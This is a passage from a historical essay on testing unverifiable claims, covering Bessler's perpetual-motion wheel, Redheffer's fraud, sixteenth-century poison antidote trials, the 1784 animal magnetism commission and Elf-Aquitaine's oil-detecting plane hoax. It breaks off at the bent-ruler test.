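The mining engineer Johann Gottfried Borlach saw the Merseburg wheel and was not persuaded. In 1716 he published an engraving of it standing close to a wall, with a man on the other side pulling a rope. The rope worked a rocking beam overhead, and the beam turned the axle through a crank. According to Jenkins, Borlach alleged that one of the posts was hollow and hid the connection. Bessler reprinted the picture to mock it, after adding handles to the axle and obscuring the crank.

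Andreas Gärtner, a model-maker in Dresden, also called the wheel a trick. He then made a good living by showing the trick himself, according to the historian Simon Schaffer in *Spin Doctors* (2013), an interview with Christopher Turner. Gärtner's show was a better objection than Borlach's drawing because it suggested that an admitted trick could pass the same demonstration.

### Fifty-three days in a sealed room

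Leibniz visited Bessler in 1714 and became a supporter, although he had long argued that gravity could not drive a machine forever. In a 1716 letter he called Bessler "one of my friends" and said he had advised him to have the wheel tested for several weeks under strict surveillance. A convincing certificate might then persuade some ruler to buy the secret.

Karl, the Landgrave (ruling prince) of Hesse-Kassel, collected clocks and steam engines. He took Bessler into his service and gave him rooms in the castle of Weissenstein, where Bessler built his largest wheel, 12 feet across and at least 14 inches thick. On 31 October 1717 Karl had him move it to another room, where visitors could walk all round it. On 12 November Karl and his officials watched the wheel turn, then closed and sealed the doors and windows. They broke the seals on 26 November, found the wheel turning and sealed the room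 again. On 4 January 1718 they found the seals intact and the wheel still running at its usual speed. *Official Examinations* adds that the walls were four feet thick and that two soldiers guarded the door.

These precautions kept anyone from coming in through the door or a window to push the wheel. A man hidden inside the drum, which was just thick enough to hold one, would have had to live there for 39 days straight without leaving any sign.

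Gould also dismissed the idea of hidden springs or clockwork, and a rough calculation supports him. If the wheel weighed 224 pounds, a figure Gould thought far too low, and friction at its three-quarter-inch iron axles equaled a tenth of that weight, each turn would use about 4.4 foot-pounds of work. At 26 turns a minute, the wheel would make nearly two million turns in 53 days. To store enough work for that, Bessler would have needed more than 300 tons of weights falling from the top of the wheel to the bottom. Someone turning a crank would have needed to supply less than three watts against the same friction, a small fraction of what an adult can keep up for hours.

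Nothing in the test stopped power from reaching the wheel through its posts. A cord could have run up inside one of them from under the floor, out of sight of the soldiers at the door. Karl ruled out the arrangement in Borlach's picture by moving the wheel away from the walls, but he did not rule out other drives through the supports. Bessler also lived in the castle and had up to twelve days between the order to move the wheel and the sealing of the room.

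No one watched the wheel while the room was sealed, although Leibniz had recommended surveillance. An unbroken seal showed only that the door had stayed shut. Later visitors found that the wheel reached full speed within two or three turns of a modest push. A helper outside could therefore have rested for weeks and started cranking only when he heard the officials arrive.

### The inspection of 1721

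Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden and a friend of Isaac Newton's, came to Kassel in the summer of 1721 with Joseph Emanuel Fischer von Erlach, the Austrian emperor's architect. Fischer spent two hours experimenting with the wheel while the Landgrave looked on. He stopped it with difficulty, restarted it very gently, and timed it as it sped back up to 26 turns a minute, or 20 when it was also working a screw that raised water.

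Fischer wrote that seeing the wheel speed up after its first push convinced him more than watching it run for a year would have done. A wheel driven only by that push would slow down. He was right that the push could not explain the acceleration, but a servant pulling a cord would also have made the wheel speed up.

The bearings were the obvious place to look for a hidden cord. 's Gravesande examined the plates on which the axle rested, saw no trace of a connection with the next room, and told Newton that nothing outside the wheel contributed to its motion. The day after the examination, Bessler smashed the machine and wrote on the wall that the professor's "impertinent curiosity" was to blame. Bessler may have feared that 's Gravesande would find a hidden drive, or that the professor would work out a real secret without paying for it.

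Jenkins doubts the inspection settled anything, because an observer could see the axle's ends turning freely in open bearings and still miss a mechanism inside the post. Gould imagined such a mechanism, in which a loop of gut ran up the post to a small wheel supporting the axle, but he thought 's Gravesande would have noticed it.

Karl, the only outsider to see inside the drum, reported that a carpenter's boy could have copied what he saw. Gould, in *The Wheel of Orffyreus 2*, points out that the drum could have held a well-made set of swinging weights even if the power came from elsewhere. The weights would have wasted little power and impressed an amateur, and Karl could have inspected them without seeing what drove the machine.

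Fischer had also suggested a deal that would have removed Bessler's excuse for secrecy. Investors in London would deposit £20,000 with the Landgrave or another holder, then examine the machine and learn how it worked. Bessler would receive the money if the motion proved perpetual, and otherwise the investors would get it back. The deal apparently never went ahead, and after Bessler's outburst there was no wheel left to examine.

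### What the maid reported

Anne Rosine Mauersbergerin, Bessler's maid, ran away from his house in 1727. She said that she, Bessler, his wife or his brother Gottfried had always turned the wheels from an adjoining room. She produced a written oath of secrecy that Bessler had forced her to sign. Kalka (2025), in *About Orffyreus' gift I have been keeping*, adds that the helpers earned two pennies an hour and often turned the machinery for whole days. It also came out that Bessler's wife had already told a government official about the deception, and that he had angrily ordered her to keep quiet.

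's Gravesande replied that he paid "little attention to what a servant can say about machines". This was a poor reason to dismiss her, since she did not need to understand a machine to know whether she had spent her days cranking it. His notes from the day after his inspection were better evidence, because they recorded no link to the next room. But even an honest expert could have missed the drive if Bessler had hidden it well.

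The wife's report and the written oath gave her account some support. It also matched Borlach's accusation, but that counts for less, because Bessler had reprinted the engraving and anyone in his household could have seen it. 's Gravesande's editor, Jean Allamand, later suggested that Bessler had given the maid a dummy wheel to turn, to mislead people who were after his secret. A judge could have tested this by watching the great wheel while telling her when to stop and start, but by 1727 the wheel had been in pieces for six years.

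Insiders can know about a side channel that no visitor would think to look for, but their knowledge helps only if someone is willing to listen. Karl had certified in 1718 that his precautions ruled out any suspicion of fraud, so his officials would have embarrassed him by taking the wife seriously. Jenkins suspects that the record of the wheel's exposure is so hazy because it embarrassed both Karl and the scholars who had vouched for the wheel.

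Jenkins treats the fraud as established, but nobody knows how the drive worked. The maid's testimony, which survives in a biographical dictionary that the court librarian at Kassel published in 1795, is unclear on the mechanical details. Schaffer calls himself "pretty open-minded" about the mechanism and guesses that a connection ran through the supports to some kind of pump outside. It is also unclear how Bessler could have driven the wheel that he moved between supports at Merseburg, or how a cord would have crossed the room at Kassel. He may have started out honestly and cheated to gain time. The answers may be in *Orffyraeana*, a collection of 665 leaves of official files on his frauds, which the library at Kassel digitised in 2020.

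### An argument that needed no access

John Desaguliers performed experiments for the Royal Society in London. In a paper he read to the Society on 9 November 1721, he argued that no arrangement of weights could keep a wheel turning.

People who tried to build perpetual motion wheels reasoned that a weight far from the axle pulls harder than an equal weight close to it, so they designed wheels whose weights moved outwards on the way down and inwards on the way up. Desaguliers, in *Remarks on Some Attempts Made towards a Perpetual Motion*, replied that they should measure how far each weight rises or falls vertically, not how far it is from the axle. In modern terms, a ten-pound weight that falls 12 feet can do 120 foot-pounds of work, and lifting it back to the top takes 120 foot-pounds by any route. Nothing is left over to overcome friction, so the wheel must slow down and stop.

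Desaguliers could make his argument without opening the drum or searching the castle. If he was right, gravity could not turn the wheel as Bessler claimed, so something else was turning it.

If a prince had consulted 's Gravesande in the same year, he would have heard the opposite. Scholars still disagreed about how to measure the "force" of a moving body. Some multiplied its mass by its speed, *mv*, and others, following Leibniz, by the square of its speed, *mv*². 's Gravesande at first favoured *mv*, and he saw that perpetual motion would be possible if that measure were correct.

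He starts from the speed of a falling body, which is √(2*gh*), where *h* is the height of the fall and *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. A fall of one foot therefore gives a speed of 8 feet per second, and a fall of four feet gives 16. To rise four feet, a body must start at the same 16 feet per second. He then supposes that a one-pound weight descends four feet by dropping one foot at a time onto a series of steps, and that a machine captures all its force at each step.

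| Measure of force | Gained in four one-foot drops | Needed to rise four feet | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mv* | 4 × 8 = 32 | 16 | 16 |
| *mv*² | 4 × 64 = 256 | 256 | 0 |

If *mv* is the right measure of force, half the force is left over in each cycle to do useful work, but none is left over if the measure is *mv*². 's Gravesande dropped weights into wax or soft clay and found that the force, judged by the depth of the dents, was proportional to the height of the fall, as *mv*² requires, and in 1722 he withdrew his argument.

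The mathematics was confusing enough that Desaguliers reached the right conclusion about the wheel while taking the other side in the dispute over how to measure force. In 1722 he insisted, in *Animadversions upon Some Experiments Relating to the Force of Moving Bodies*, that force was proportional to *mv*, as he said most mathematicians believed. His case against the wheel still held because he was comparing linked weights that move at the same moment. Over equal times, the distances they rise and fall are proportional to their vertical speeds, so it makes no difference whether one uses *mv* or *mv*².

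Even after giving up his argument, 's Gravesande still believed in Bessler's wheel. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli had suggested that Bessler was combining gravity with some other active principle in nature, and 's Gravesande held a similar view for the rest of his life. Desaguliers's reasoning could not exclude this, because it covered only machines driven by weights. Schaffer notes that a proof against every kind of perpetual motion came only with nineteenth-century thermodynamics. The Paris Academy of Sciences nevertheless stopped considering such machines in 1775, and patent offices later imposed their own restrictions.

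A judge who applies an impossibility argument must also be sure that the argument applies to the machine. In 1774 the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg examined a clock in England that its owner, Cox, exhibited as a perpetual motion machine. Kalka explains that it contained two hundredweight of mercury and that changes in air pressure wound its spring. It was therefore not a perpetual motion machine, but such a clock could have passed Karl's test without fraud. A judge who refused to look at any machine that ran without being wound by hand would have turned away a clock that worked.

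The same principle is useful against inventors who are not cheating. Around the end of the First World War, an American inventor named Giragossian spent perhaps a fortnight speeding up a heavy flywheel with a motor of about a quarter of a horsepower. When he braked it, the flywheel briefly delivered several hundred horsepower, and he concluded that he had created power. Guards would not have exposed this mistake, because he had hidden nothing. A quarter of a horsepower for 14 days amounts to 84 horsepower-hours, which is enough, ignoring losses, to supply 300 horsepower for 17 minutes.

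### Redheffer's gears

Charles Redheffer exhibited a perpetual motion machine in Philadelphia in 1812 and 1813 and charged the public to see it. Weighted cars on sloping planes seemed to turn a large horizontal wheel, whose toothed edge drove a smaller wheel and other machinery. Hering writes in *The Redheffer Fiasco* (1924) that the Pennsylvania legislature appointed a commission to investigate. Its members found the house locked and the key missing, so they had to look at the machine through a barred window.

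One commissioner, Nathan Sellers, had brought his young son Coleman, who noticed the wear on the gears. When one toothed wheel drives another, it presses on one face of each tooth and wears that face smooth. If the second wheel drives the first, the opposite faces wear instead. Coleman saw that the wear was on the wrong side, so the small wheel was driving the large one. He did not know where the power came from, but it could not come from the weighted cars.

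His father then had a mechanic build a copy driven by hidden clockwork. Live Science's *Perpetual Motion Machines* names the mechanic as Lukens. Redheffer believed the copy was a real perpetual motion machine and tried to buy a share in it, which he would have had little reason to do if his own machine worked.

The same machine or a duplicate appeared in New York in 1813, though American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work?* leaves it uncertain whether Redheffer was the exhibitor. Robert Fulton, the steamboat builder, heard the machine's speed vary within each turn, as it would with a hand crank, and declared that someone was turning one. He offered to pay for any damage if he was wrong, then knocked away some thin strips of wood that seemed only to steady the frame against the wall. A catgut string ran inside one of them, through the wall and along the upper floor to a back loft, where an old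 man sat turning a crank.

Sellers and Fulton looked for signs in the machine itself that something outside was driving it, so they did not have to guess in advance how the power reached it. Fulton searched for the string only after he had heard the crank. Bessler covered his wheel, which left his visitors fewer signs to examine. The method also requires someone who knows how gears wear, and Fulton might not have heard a smoother drive.

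### Routes that nobody thought to close

A guarded demonstration rules out only the hidden power sources that its designers have thought of, and searchers who find nothing are easily misled in the same way. In 1854 the New York *Journal of Commerce* admired a machine by James Hendrickson of New Jersey that was attached to some clockwork. The paper assumed that the machine was driving the clockwork rather than the reverse. According to American Heritage, opponents later had Hendrickson seized for trickery and took an axe to the machine's cylinder. They found no concealed spring, and the paper concluded that the machine had "gone of itself".

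For about 25 years, John Keely of Philadelphia demonstrated a motor that seemed to run on a little water. He started it by striking a tuning fork or playing a harmonica. The power came from a high-pressure hydraulic system built into the house, which a visitor who examined only the motor would have missed.

Karl would have done better to let Borlach or Gärtner choose the room, supply the posts and wait in the surrounding rooms while the wheel ran, because they had already thought of a way to cheat that he had not ruled out, and they wanted to find it. A judge can also try to make a hidden helper react. Gould quotes a writer of 1785 on a supposedly mechanical wheel in London. When someone put snuff into it, a sneeze came from inside.

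Even taking a machine apart may not show whether it is genuine. Gould once saw a small perpetual motion wheel that ran on concealed clockwork. A competent watch-repairer had dismantled it, cleaned it and put it back together without discovering the fraud.

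## Comparing with and without: poison antidotes and animal magnetism

A judge who cannot discover how something works, even by taking it apart, can still compare what happens with and without it. The comparison is especially useful in medicine, where nobody can watch a remedy act and many patients get better on their own. Popes and princes tested poison antidotes this way in the sixteenth century. In 1784 a French royal commission testing animal magnetism also kept patients from knowing whether they were receiving the treatment.

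### Two prisoners in Rome

In the summer of 1524 the surgeon Gregorio Caravita offered Pope Clement VII an oil that he said would counteract any poison. Clement had good reason to want one. Taape (2022), in *Alisha Rankin, The Poison Trials*, notes that an autopsy had confirmed that one of his two immediate predecessors was poisoned, and that many people thought poison caused the plague.

To test Caravita's oil, the pope gave his doctors two Corsicans sentenced to death for theft and murder. Nature's *The grisly trials that gave poison to prisoners* (2021) recounts that the doctors fed both men marzipan cakes laced with aconite, a deadly plant poison. When the men began to writhe and scream, Caravita rubbed his oil on one of them. That man survived and went to the galleys for life. The other took four hours to die. Nobody had told either prisoner what was in the cakes, so the doctors had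 deceived both men as well as torturing one to death.

The untreated man's death showed that the cakes could kill. If the doctors had poisoned only one man and he had lived, they could not have told whether the oil had saved him or the dose had been too small. Weak doses were a problem in practice. *Anecdotes and Antidotes* (Rankin, 2017) describes trials of bezoar stones, hard lumps from the stomachs of animals, at the court of Emperor Ferdinand I. The emperor's surgeon kept food from one prisoner before his trial because physicians in an earlier case had struggled to get the poison to work.

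The subjects who go without the treatment in such a comparison are now called the control group. A text that physicians attributed to Galen, the most influential medical writer of antiquity, had already recommended dividing animals into two groups and giving the antidote to only one. According to Rankin, though, earlier writers mostly suggested such tests to check whether a batch of a known antidote was stale or fraudulent, and assumed that a good batch worked.

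One man in each group is very little evidence. If Caravita's oil did nothing, and each prisoner independently had the same chance *p* of surviving the poison, the treated man would live and the untreated man would die with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half, so a useless oil could have produced the pope's result up to a quarter of the time. If the dose killed nine men in ten, the figure would be only 9%, but a single death does not show how deadly a dose is.

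The calculation also assumes that nothing about the two men affected which of them got the oil. If Caravita was free to choose after both had fallen ill, he could have picked the one who looked stronger.

The pope's physician, his pharmacist and a Roman senator then ran a second test, partly to make sure nobody had tricked them. They gave arsenic and the antidote to a condemned murderer from Mantua, and he survived as well. This time they killed nobody because they did not poison a second prisoner and leave him untreated, but without that comparison they could not rule out that the dose was too weak to kill.

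### Berthold's clay tablets

In 1580 a miner, Andreas Berthold, travelled around Germany selling tablets of Silesian clay, which he advertised as an antidote to every poison and a cure for plague. Rankin and Rivest (2016), in *Medicine, Monopoly, and the Premodern State*, describe how he invited the authorities to test them. The mayor of Jülich poisoned two dogs and treated one, which lived while the other died. Wilhelm IV of Hesse-Kassel had his physicians run a test with eight dogs and four poisons. All four treated dogs lived. Three of the untreated dogs died in agony. The prince took pity on the fourth and gave it half a dose of the clay, and it recovered.

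If each poison went to a pair of dogs, one treated and one untreated, the prince had three complete comparisons and spoiled the fourth by treating both dogs. Useless tablets would give the right result in all three at most one time in 64 (¼ × ¼ × ¼). Luck is a much poorer explanation here than it was for the pope's two prisoners. The test still depended on the physicians giving every dog a fair dose, and nobody had tested the tablets against plague.

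Count Wolfgang II of Hohenlohe, who would later assay the Duke of Württemberg's "fixed silver", wanted to know whether the clay also worked on people. In 1581 his physicians tried it on a condemned man, who survived. By then rulers felt they needed the prisoner's consent, or at least the appearance of it. Taape says the count's advisers wrote a script in which the prisoner proposed the trial himself.

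Such trials were rare. *A Poisonous Legacy* (Tarrant, 2022) reports Rankin's estimate of around six human poison trials across Europe in their heyday, between 1560 and 1590. Physicians tested most other drugs by giving them to sick people and telling one another about the successes.

### Mesmer's offer

Antidotes were unusually easy to test, because the physician could give the poison himself and the patient's survival or death was usually a clear result. Other remedies were harder to test. In the 1680s Louis XIV's naval secretary had the physician Adrien Helvétius try a secret dysentery remedy on Paris hospital patients while two royal practitioners supervised, and Helvétius won a monopoly in 1688. But Rankin and Rivest mention no untreated patients for comparison, and people often recover from dysentery without treatment.

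Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician who had moved from Vienna to Paris in 1778, proposed a way around this difficulty. He taught that an invisible fluid filled the universe and every living body, that disturbances in its flow caused all disease, and that he could correct them by touch and gesture. He called both the fluid and his use of it animal magnetism. He refused to explain his method until the government approved his discovery and paid him for it.

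In September 1780 Mesmer asked the Paris Faculty of Medicine to join him in a trial that would judge only results. Donaldson (2014), in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, translates his terms. The Faculty, alone or with Mesmer, would choose 24 patients with any diseases except, probably, venereal ones. Lots would assign twelve patients to Mesmer and twelve to the Faculty's doctors, who would use ordinary treatments. The two sides would agree on the form and dates of the examinations in advance. Government representatives, none of them members of a medical body, would attend each examination and sign the reports. Mesmer asked the government to pay for the patients' upkeep but asked for no fee.

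Assigning patients by lot, now called random allocation, prevents either side from taking the easier cases, which Caravita may have been able to do. Donaldson thinks that Mesmer's trial may be only the second of its kind to be proposed, after one that the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont devised around 1643, which also never took place.

Donaldson also objects that drawing lots could not have made the groups comparable when the patients had so many different diseases. With only 24 patients, one side might well have received more of the hopeless cases. But with random allocation, we can calculate how often such an imbalance would mislead the judge. Suppose 12 of the patients were going to improve whoever treated them. The number of those 12 who went to Mesmer would then depend only on the lots.

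| Improved under Mesmer | Improved under the Faculty | Chance of a result at least this good for Mesmer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 34% |
| 8 | 4 | 11% |
| 9 | 3 | 2% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2% |

These chances are the same for any mixture of diseases. A score of eight to four would have been weak evidence for Mesmer, but nine to three would have been hard to dismiss as luck. The mixture could still have hidden a small benefit.

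The offer was serious, because the officials could have judged the result without knowing anything about the fluid. A sick person choosing between Mesmer and a Faculty doctor mainly needed to know whose patients did better. But a win for Mesmer would not have shown that the fluid existed. The patients would have known who was treating them, and their hopes might have affected how they felt. The Faculty's doctors might also have harmed their patients by bleeding and purging them, so Mesmer could have won even if his treatment had no effect.

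### Why the Faculty refused

Charles Deslon, a member of the Faculty and a friend of Mesmer's, presented the terms on 18 September 1780. A colleague named de Vauzèmes spoke first, calling Mesmer a charlatan and urging the Faculty to reject, without examination, any new cure contrary to sound medical practice. The Faculty turned the proposal down and threatened to strike Deslon off its list of doctors unless he renounced his published observations on magnetism within a year. According to Mesmer's own account, translated in the James Lind Library, an online history of how people have tested treatments, the Faculty also barred Deslon from its deliberations for that year.

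The Faculty's doctors also had a good deal to lose. *Un nouveau remède pour un nouveau public* (Coquillard, 2023) explains that the Faculty's highest graduates held a monopoly on practising medicine in the capital, shared only with the court physicians. Mesmer was asking them to test their treatments against his in front of witnesses from outside the profession. They had little to gain from beating a man they already considered a fraud, and losing might have led patients to question the monopoly.

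They were right to doubt the fluid, but they never checked whether the treatment helped. When Mesmer published his terms in a newspaper, many people thought the Faculty had behaved arrogantly.

### The commissioners try it themselves

Mesmer took his case to the government and to Queen Marie Antoinette. In the spring of 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission of four doctors from the Faculty and five members of the Academy of Sciences. They included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly and Benjamin Franklin, who represented the United States in Paris. Mesmer refused to let anyone test whether animal magnetism existed, but Deslon, who by then had his own practice, agreed to demonstrate it.

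At Deslon's house the commissioners saw patients sitting in rows round an oak tub. Bent iron rods stuck out of its lid, and the patients pressed them against whatever part of the body was ill. Deslon and his assistants pointed rods at them, stared at them and pressed their abdomens, often for a long time, while someone played the piano. Some patients felt nothing. Others went into convulsions, which Deslon's circle called crises. These could last more than three hours, and one patient's crisis soon set off others. The commissioners tested the tub with an electrometer and an iron needle and found nothing electric or magnetic in it.

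Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge magnetism by its cures. They declined, because so many sick people recover without treatment. They cited a poor woman who had survived a malignant fever while lying on straw and drinking water. They wrote that removing the doubt would take "an infinite number of cures" and perhaps several centuries. This was too pessimistic, because the trial Mesmer had proposed would have accounted for natural recovery. The Faculty's twelve patients would have had the same chance of recovering naturally as his own.

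The commissioners looked instead for immediate effects on the body, and tested themselves first. They sat round a private tub once a week for up to two and a half hours, and later for three days in a row, and felt nothing they could attribute to magnetism. They then watched Deslon treat 14 sick people. Nine felt nothing, including a six-year-old boy with a diseased knee and a nine-year-old girl who suffered from convulsions.

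The three clearest reactions came from poor patients. The commissioners suspected that people who were ignorant, in awe of those present and paid to attend would expect to feel something and want to please. Their suspicion was partly class prejudice and only a guess, so they designed experiments to test it.

### Magnetism without belief, and belief without magnetism

In a blind test, the person tested does not know whether the supposed cause is present. Lavoisier drew up a plan to test magnetism and the imagination separately. According to the James Lind Library, the commission's experiments are the first known blind comparisons of two treatments, and Lavoisier is the most likely designer if any one person was responsible. Franklin probably had little to do with the design, since Bailly wrote to him in June 1784 to say he would come and tell him the plan.

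The commissioners began with a doctor named Jumelin, who magnetised people by a method of his own. He had no effect on his first ten subjects. The eleventh, a woman who worked as a porter, felt heat wherever he pointed his fingers. When the commissioners blindfolded her, the places where she felt heat no longer matched where he pointed. They then let her believe that Jumelin was magnetising her when he was doing nothing, and she felt heat and pain in her eyes and ears. After a quarter of an hour they signalled him to start, and some of her sensations went away.

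For later subjects they used a blindfold made of two rubber cups filled with eiderdown, which shut out all light. One wearer, a man with a good knowledge of medicine, said his lower back felt as hot as a stove, although nobody was magnetising him.

None of these people had gone into convulsions, so the commissioners asked Deslon for more sensitive subjects. He brought a boy of about twelve, who had already reacted strongly to magnetism, to Franklin's house in Passy, outside Paris. The boy stayed indoors with a companion while Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in the garden. The commissioners wanted Deslon to leave, but he insisted on pointing his stick at the tree. They made him stand far away and stood between him and the boy to stop him signalling.

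They led the blindfolded boy to four other trees and had him embrace each for two minutes. He sweated and coughed at the first, which was about 27 feet from the apricot tree, and felt dazed at the second. At the third, 38 feet away, he said he thought he was getting close. At the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went rigid.

Deslon said that all trees are naturally magnetised and that his presence had strengthened them. The commissioners answered that, if so, a sensitive person could not walk through a garden without convulsions. They also pointed out that the boy had sat opposite Deslon in the coach to Passy and felt nothing.

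The commissioners tested two of Deslon's women patients at the same house. The first, called P. in the report, had cataracts. They blindfolded her, and one commissioner pretended to be Deslon while another pretended to speak to him. Within three minutes she was shivering, and soon she was beating her hands together and stamping. The other patient, Mademoiselle B., sat without a blindfold in front of a closed door. The commissioners told her that Deslon was magnetising her from the other side, and in the third minute she had a violent crisis and bit her hand hard enough to leave tooth marks. Lavoisier's plan had called for someone to take the patient's pulse, but the commissioners did not touch either woman, so nobody could say that they had passed on the fluid by accident.

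P. later went to Lavoisier's house, where the commissioners handed her several unmagnetised porcelain cups. She began to react at the second and had a full crisis at the fourth. Deslon then gave her water in a cup he had magnetised. She drank it calmly and said she felt much better. Investigators later used similar tests on people who claimed to detect hidden objects.

The best of the experiments used Mademoiselle B. again. The commissioners replaced the door between two rooms with a frame covered in two layers of paper, since Deslon had taught them that magnetism passes through paper. They invited her on the pretext of some linen work and left her only one place to sit, right in front of the frame. One of the commission's doctors, who had already produced effects with magnetism, spent half an hour magnetising her through the paper from a foot and a half away. She chatted cheerfully and said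 she was well.

To test whether she was just less sensitive that day, the same commissioner walked into her room and offered to magnetise her. He kept the same distance and did not touch her. He also reversed the magnetic "poles", so by Deslon's rules the treatment should have failed. She felt ill after three minutes and had a complete crisis within twelve. He then told her it was time to finish and crossed his fingers in front of her, without changing the poles. Three minutes later she felt normal.

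These tests had weaknesses. The commissioners knew whether anyone was really magnetising the subject, and in some experiments they deliberately asked leading questions. At the paper frame, a companion kept Mademoiselle B. talking, which may have distracted her from faint sensations. But magnetism was supposed to cause convulsions, and she had already had one at Passy when nobody was magnetising her. If the fluid produced such attacks, half an hour of it should have had some effect on one of Deslon's most sensitive patients.

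### The fluid and the relief

The commissioners concluded that the fluid did not exist. Imagination could produce convulsions on its own, they said, but "magnetism without imagination produces nothing". They attributed the scenes round the tub to imagination, pressure on the abdomen and people's tendency to imitate one another.

A second commission, for the Royal Society of Medicine, also examined Deslon's practice that year, and both commissions reported against it. Deslon, writing as D'Eslon, replied that one commissioner, Jussieu, had disagreed with the rest and was the only one who had thought it necessary to follow his treatments. Mesmer objected that the commissioners had tested Deslon's magnetism and not his own.

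The royal commissioners had expected this and answered it in a note to their report. Deslon had been Mesmer's pupil for several years and had treated patients alongside him. His principles matched the 27 propositions Mesmer had published in 1779, and his patients had the same kind of crises as Mesmer's. If Mesmer now had a grander theory, the commissioners did not need to know it, because they were judging effects.

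This was a reasonable answer, though it could not exclude a secret technique that Mesmer had never shown to Deslon. Mesmer's wish to protect his secret was a reason to refuse an inspection, but he could have settled the matter without revealing it by taking a blind test. He could have stood behind a paper screen and magnetised a patient, or not, according to lots that the commissioners drew, while the patient reported what she felt.

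The commissioners did not deny that patients felt real changes. Bailly told the Academy of Sciences that the effects were real and that their causes lay in the mind, and he thought they might be the beginning of a new science. The report described how a doctor named Sigault had pretended to be one of Mesmer's initiates and relieved an artist's migraine on a Paris bridge with a few gestures. Deslon had asked in 1780 why doctors should not practise the medicine of the imagination if it worked best.

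The commission never tested whether Deslon's patients recovered faster than others. Its members warned on general medical grounds that repeated convulsions were dangerous. In a secret report to the king, they stated flatly that there were "no real cures", but they had little evidence for this because they had refused to study cures. According to a summary of Mesmer's doctrine among Lavoisier's papers, the fluid cured some people who felt nothing during treatment. Blind tests of sensation could not refute that claim. The commissioners could only reply, as they did to similar objections, that anyone who proposes a new cause must produce effects that known causes cannot explain.

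To find out whether magnetism healed anyone, a judge would have had to combine Mesmer's lots with the commissioners' deception, by sending half of the patients to someone who only pretended to magnetise them. The English physician John Haygarth used similar deception to test tractors, metal rods that practitioners used to treat rheumatism. In work published in 1800, he found that wooden imitations relieved the symptoms about as well. He advised anyone repeating the experiment to do it "with due solemnity" and to tell the patient about the wonderful cures beforehand, because otherwise the wooden rods would not work so well.

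## Questions whose answers the claimant does not know

The French commissioners could test the blindfolded boy at Passy because they knew which tree Deslon had magnetised and the boy did not. A judge can test many other claimed powers in the same way, by asking the claimant to use the power alone to find a fact that the judge knows and the claimant doesn't. This hidden-answer test can cost almost nothing, and the judge does not need to know how the power is supposed to work. In the 1970s the French state oil company Elf-Aquitaine went three years without a proper hidden-answer test and spent roughly 800 million francs on a machine before a physicist used a ruler to expose it.

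### Maps that Elf already had

Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian television repairman, and Count Alain de Villegas, a Belgian engineer, told Elf that they could detect oil from an aeroplane. The first oil shock had just left France anxious about its supplies. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists recounts that the two men would not let Elf's engineers examine the equipment, saying that it gave off dangerous radiation or was too secret. When the questions annoyed them, they threatened to sell it to the Americans. They also said it could find submerged nuclear submarines, and the French authorities began to treat it as a military secret.

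Le Monde (1984) explains that one device, Delta, searched from high altitude and squeaked when it detected oil, while the other, Omega, examined a site from the ground and displayed still black-and-white pictures. During ground trials the inventors hid the main part of the apparatus under a tent, and observers watched a screen in a van some distance away.

In 1976 the inventors put their equipment behind curtains in a twin-engine plane and flew it over oil fields that Elf already knew. Lights flashed, coloured shapes appeared on television monitors, and the equipment printed a map that closely resembled the one in Elf's files. Pierre Guillaumat, Elf's president and a mining engineer with long experience of oil exploration, was convinced. In May he signed a contract that committed Elf to paying 200 million Swiss francs unconditionally.

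The maps looked like Elf's because the inventors had copied Elf's. AAPG blames a mole inside the company, but the inventors may not have needed one. In a confidential report completed in January 1981, the Court of Auditors, which checks the accounts of French state companies, concluded that Elf's own leaders had deliberately given the inventors technical and geological information about known deposits and old boreholes. Le Monde printed the report's conclusions three years later.

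Elf had therefore given the claimants the large stock of right answers, unknown to outsiders, that it could have used to test them. The close match should also have worried Guillaumat. Oil companies infer the outline of a field from a limited number of wells and measurements, so their maps contain errors, and the readings of a new instrument that really detected oil should have differed from the maps in places. Elf could have checked for copying by adding a false bulge to one of the maps it supplied and seeing whether the bulge appeared in the claimants' results.

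### Dry wells and their excuses

Elf tried to test the device by drilling where it indicated new oil. In January 1977 the company began a well at Montégut in south-western France and reached 4,483 metres without finding oil. The inventors replied that Elf had put the well in the wrong place and missed the reservoir.

Elf began the next well that year in Zululand, South Africa, where the device had shown a large deposit shaped like a bone. The company's geologists opposed the well because they doubted the area held oil. The drillers went through more than 2,000 metres of basalt, and at 6,083 metres the pipe stuck. By then the drilling had taken nearly 600 days and 100 million francs. According to AAPG, the drillers were already some 1,500 metres below the predicted oil, but the inventors said they should have gone 200 metres deeper.

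The auditors called drilling a costly and inconclusive test of the oil detector. A dry well was weak evidence against it as long as Elf accepted an excuse afterwards, and a successful one could have been luck. If one in ten exploratory wells strikes oil without the detector's help, three wells chosen at random have a 27% chance of at least one success. In a footnote, the auditors wondered what would have happened if Elf had struck oil by chance, or if the inventors had been clever enough to choose their sites from ordinary geological surveys.

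Elf signed a second contract in June 1978. By then Albin Chalandon had replaced Guillaumat as president, though Guillaumat stayed in charge of the project. Chalandon was somewhat sceptical, but he asked the prime minister, Raymond Barre, for written approval instead of arranging a test. Barre gave it based on a file from Elf that the auditors later found incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. Chalandon and the government could now each cite the other's judgement, although neither had checked the machine.

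Secrecy had kept out most of the people who might have objected. Elf brought in no scientist able to judge the method until late 1978. The physicists and electronics specialists who joined the project that summer had orders to learn and understand the method, and the auditors noted that nobody had asked them to question it.

### The bent ruler

By the end of 1978 Bonassoli was saying he had discovered a new particle and could teach it to recognise oil. The circuit diagrams were always mislaid, but Elf got hold of an electronic tube that the inventors said they had modified, and found it identical to the Japanese manufacturer's standard model.

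In February 1979 the industry ministry sent Jules Horowitz, who directed fundamental research at France's Atomic Energy Commission. Bonassoli had a standard demonstration for newcomers, in which Omega displayed a drawing placed behind a wall. This worked as a hidden-answer test only if Bonassoli could not find out beforehand what the drawing showed.

On 24 May 1979 Horowitz asked Bonassoli to repeat the demonstration with a ruler. Once behind the wall, Horowitz partly broke the ruler and bent it into a V (an L, according to AAPG) without telling Bonassoli. The screen showed a straight, horizontal ruler.

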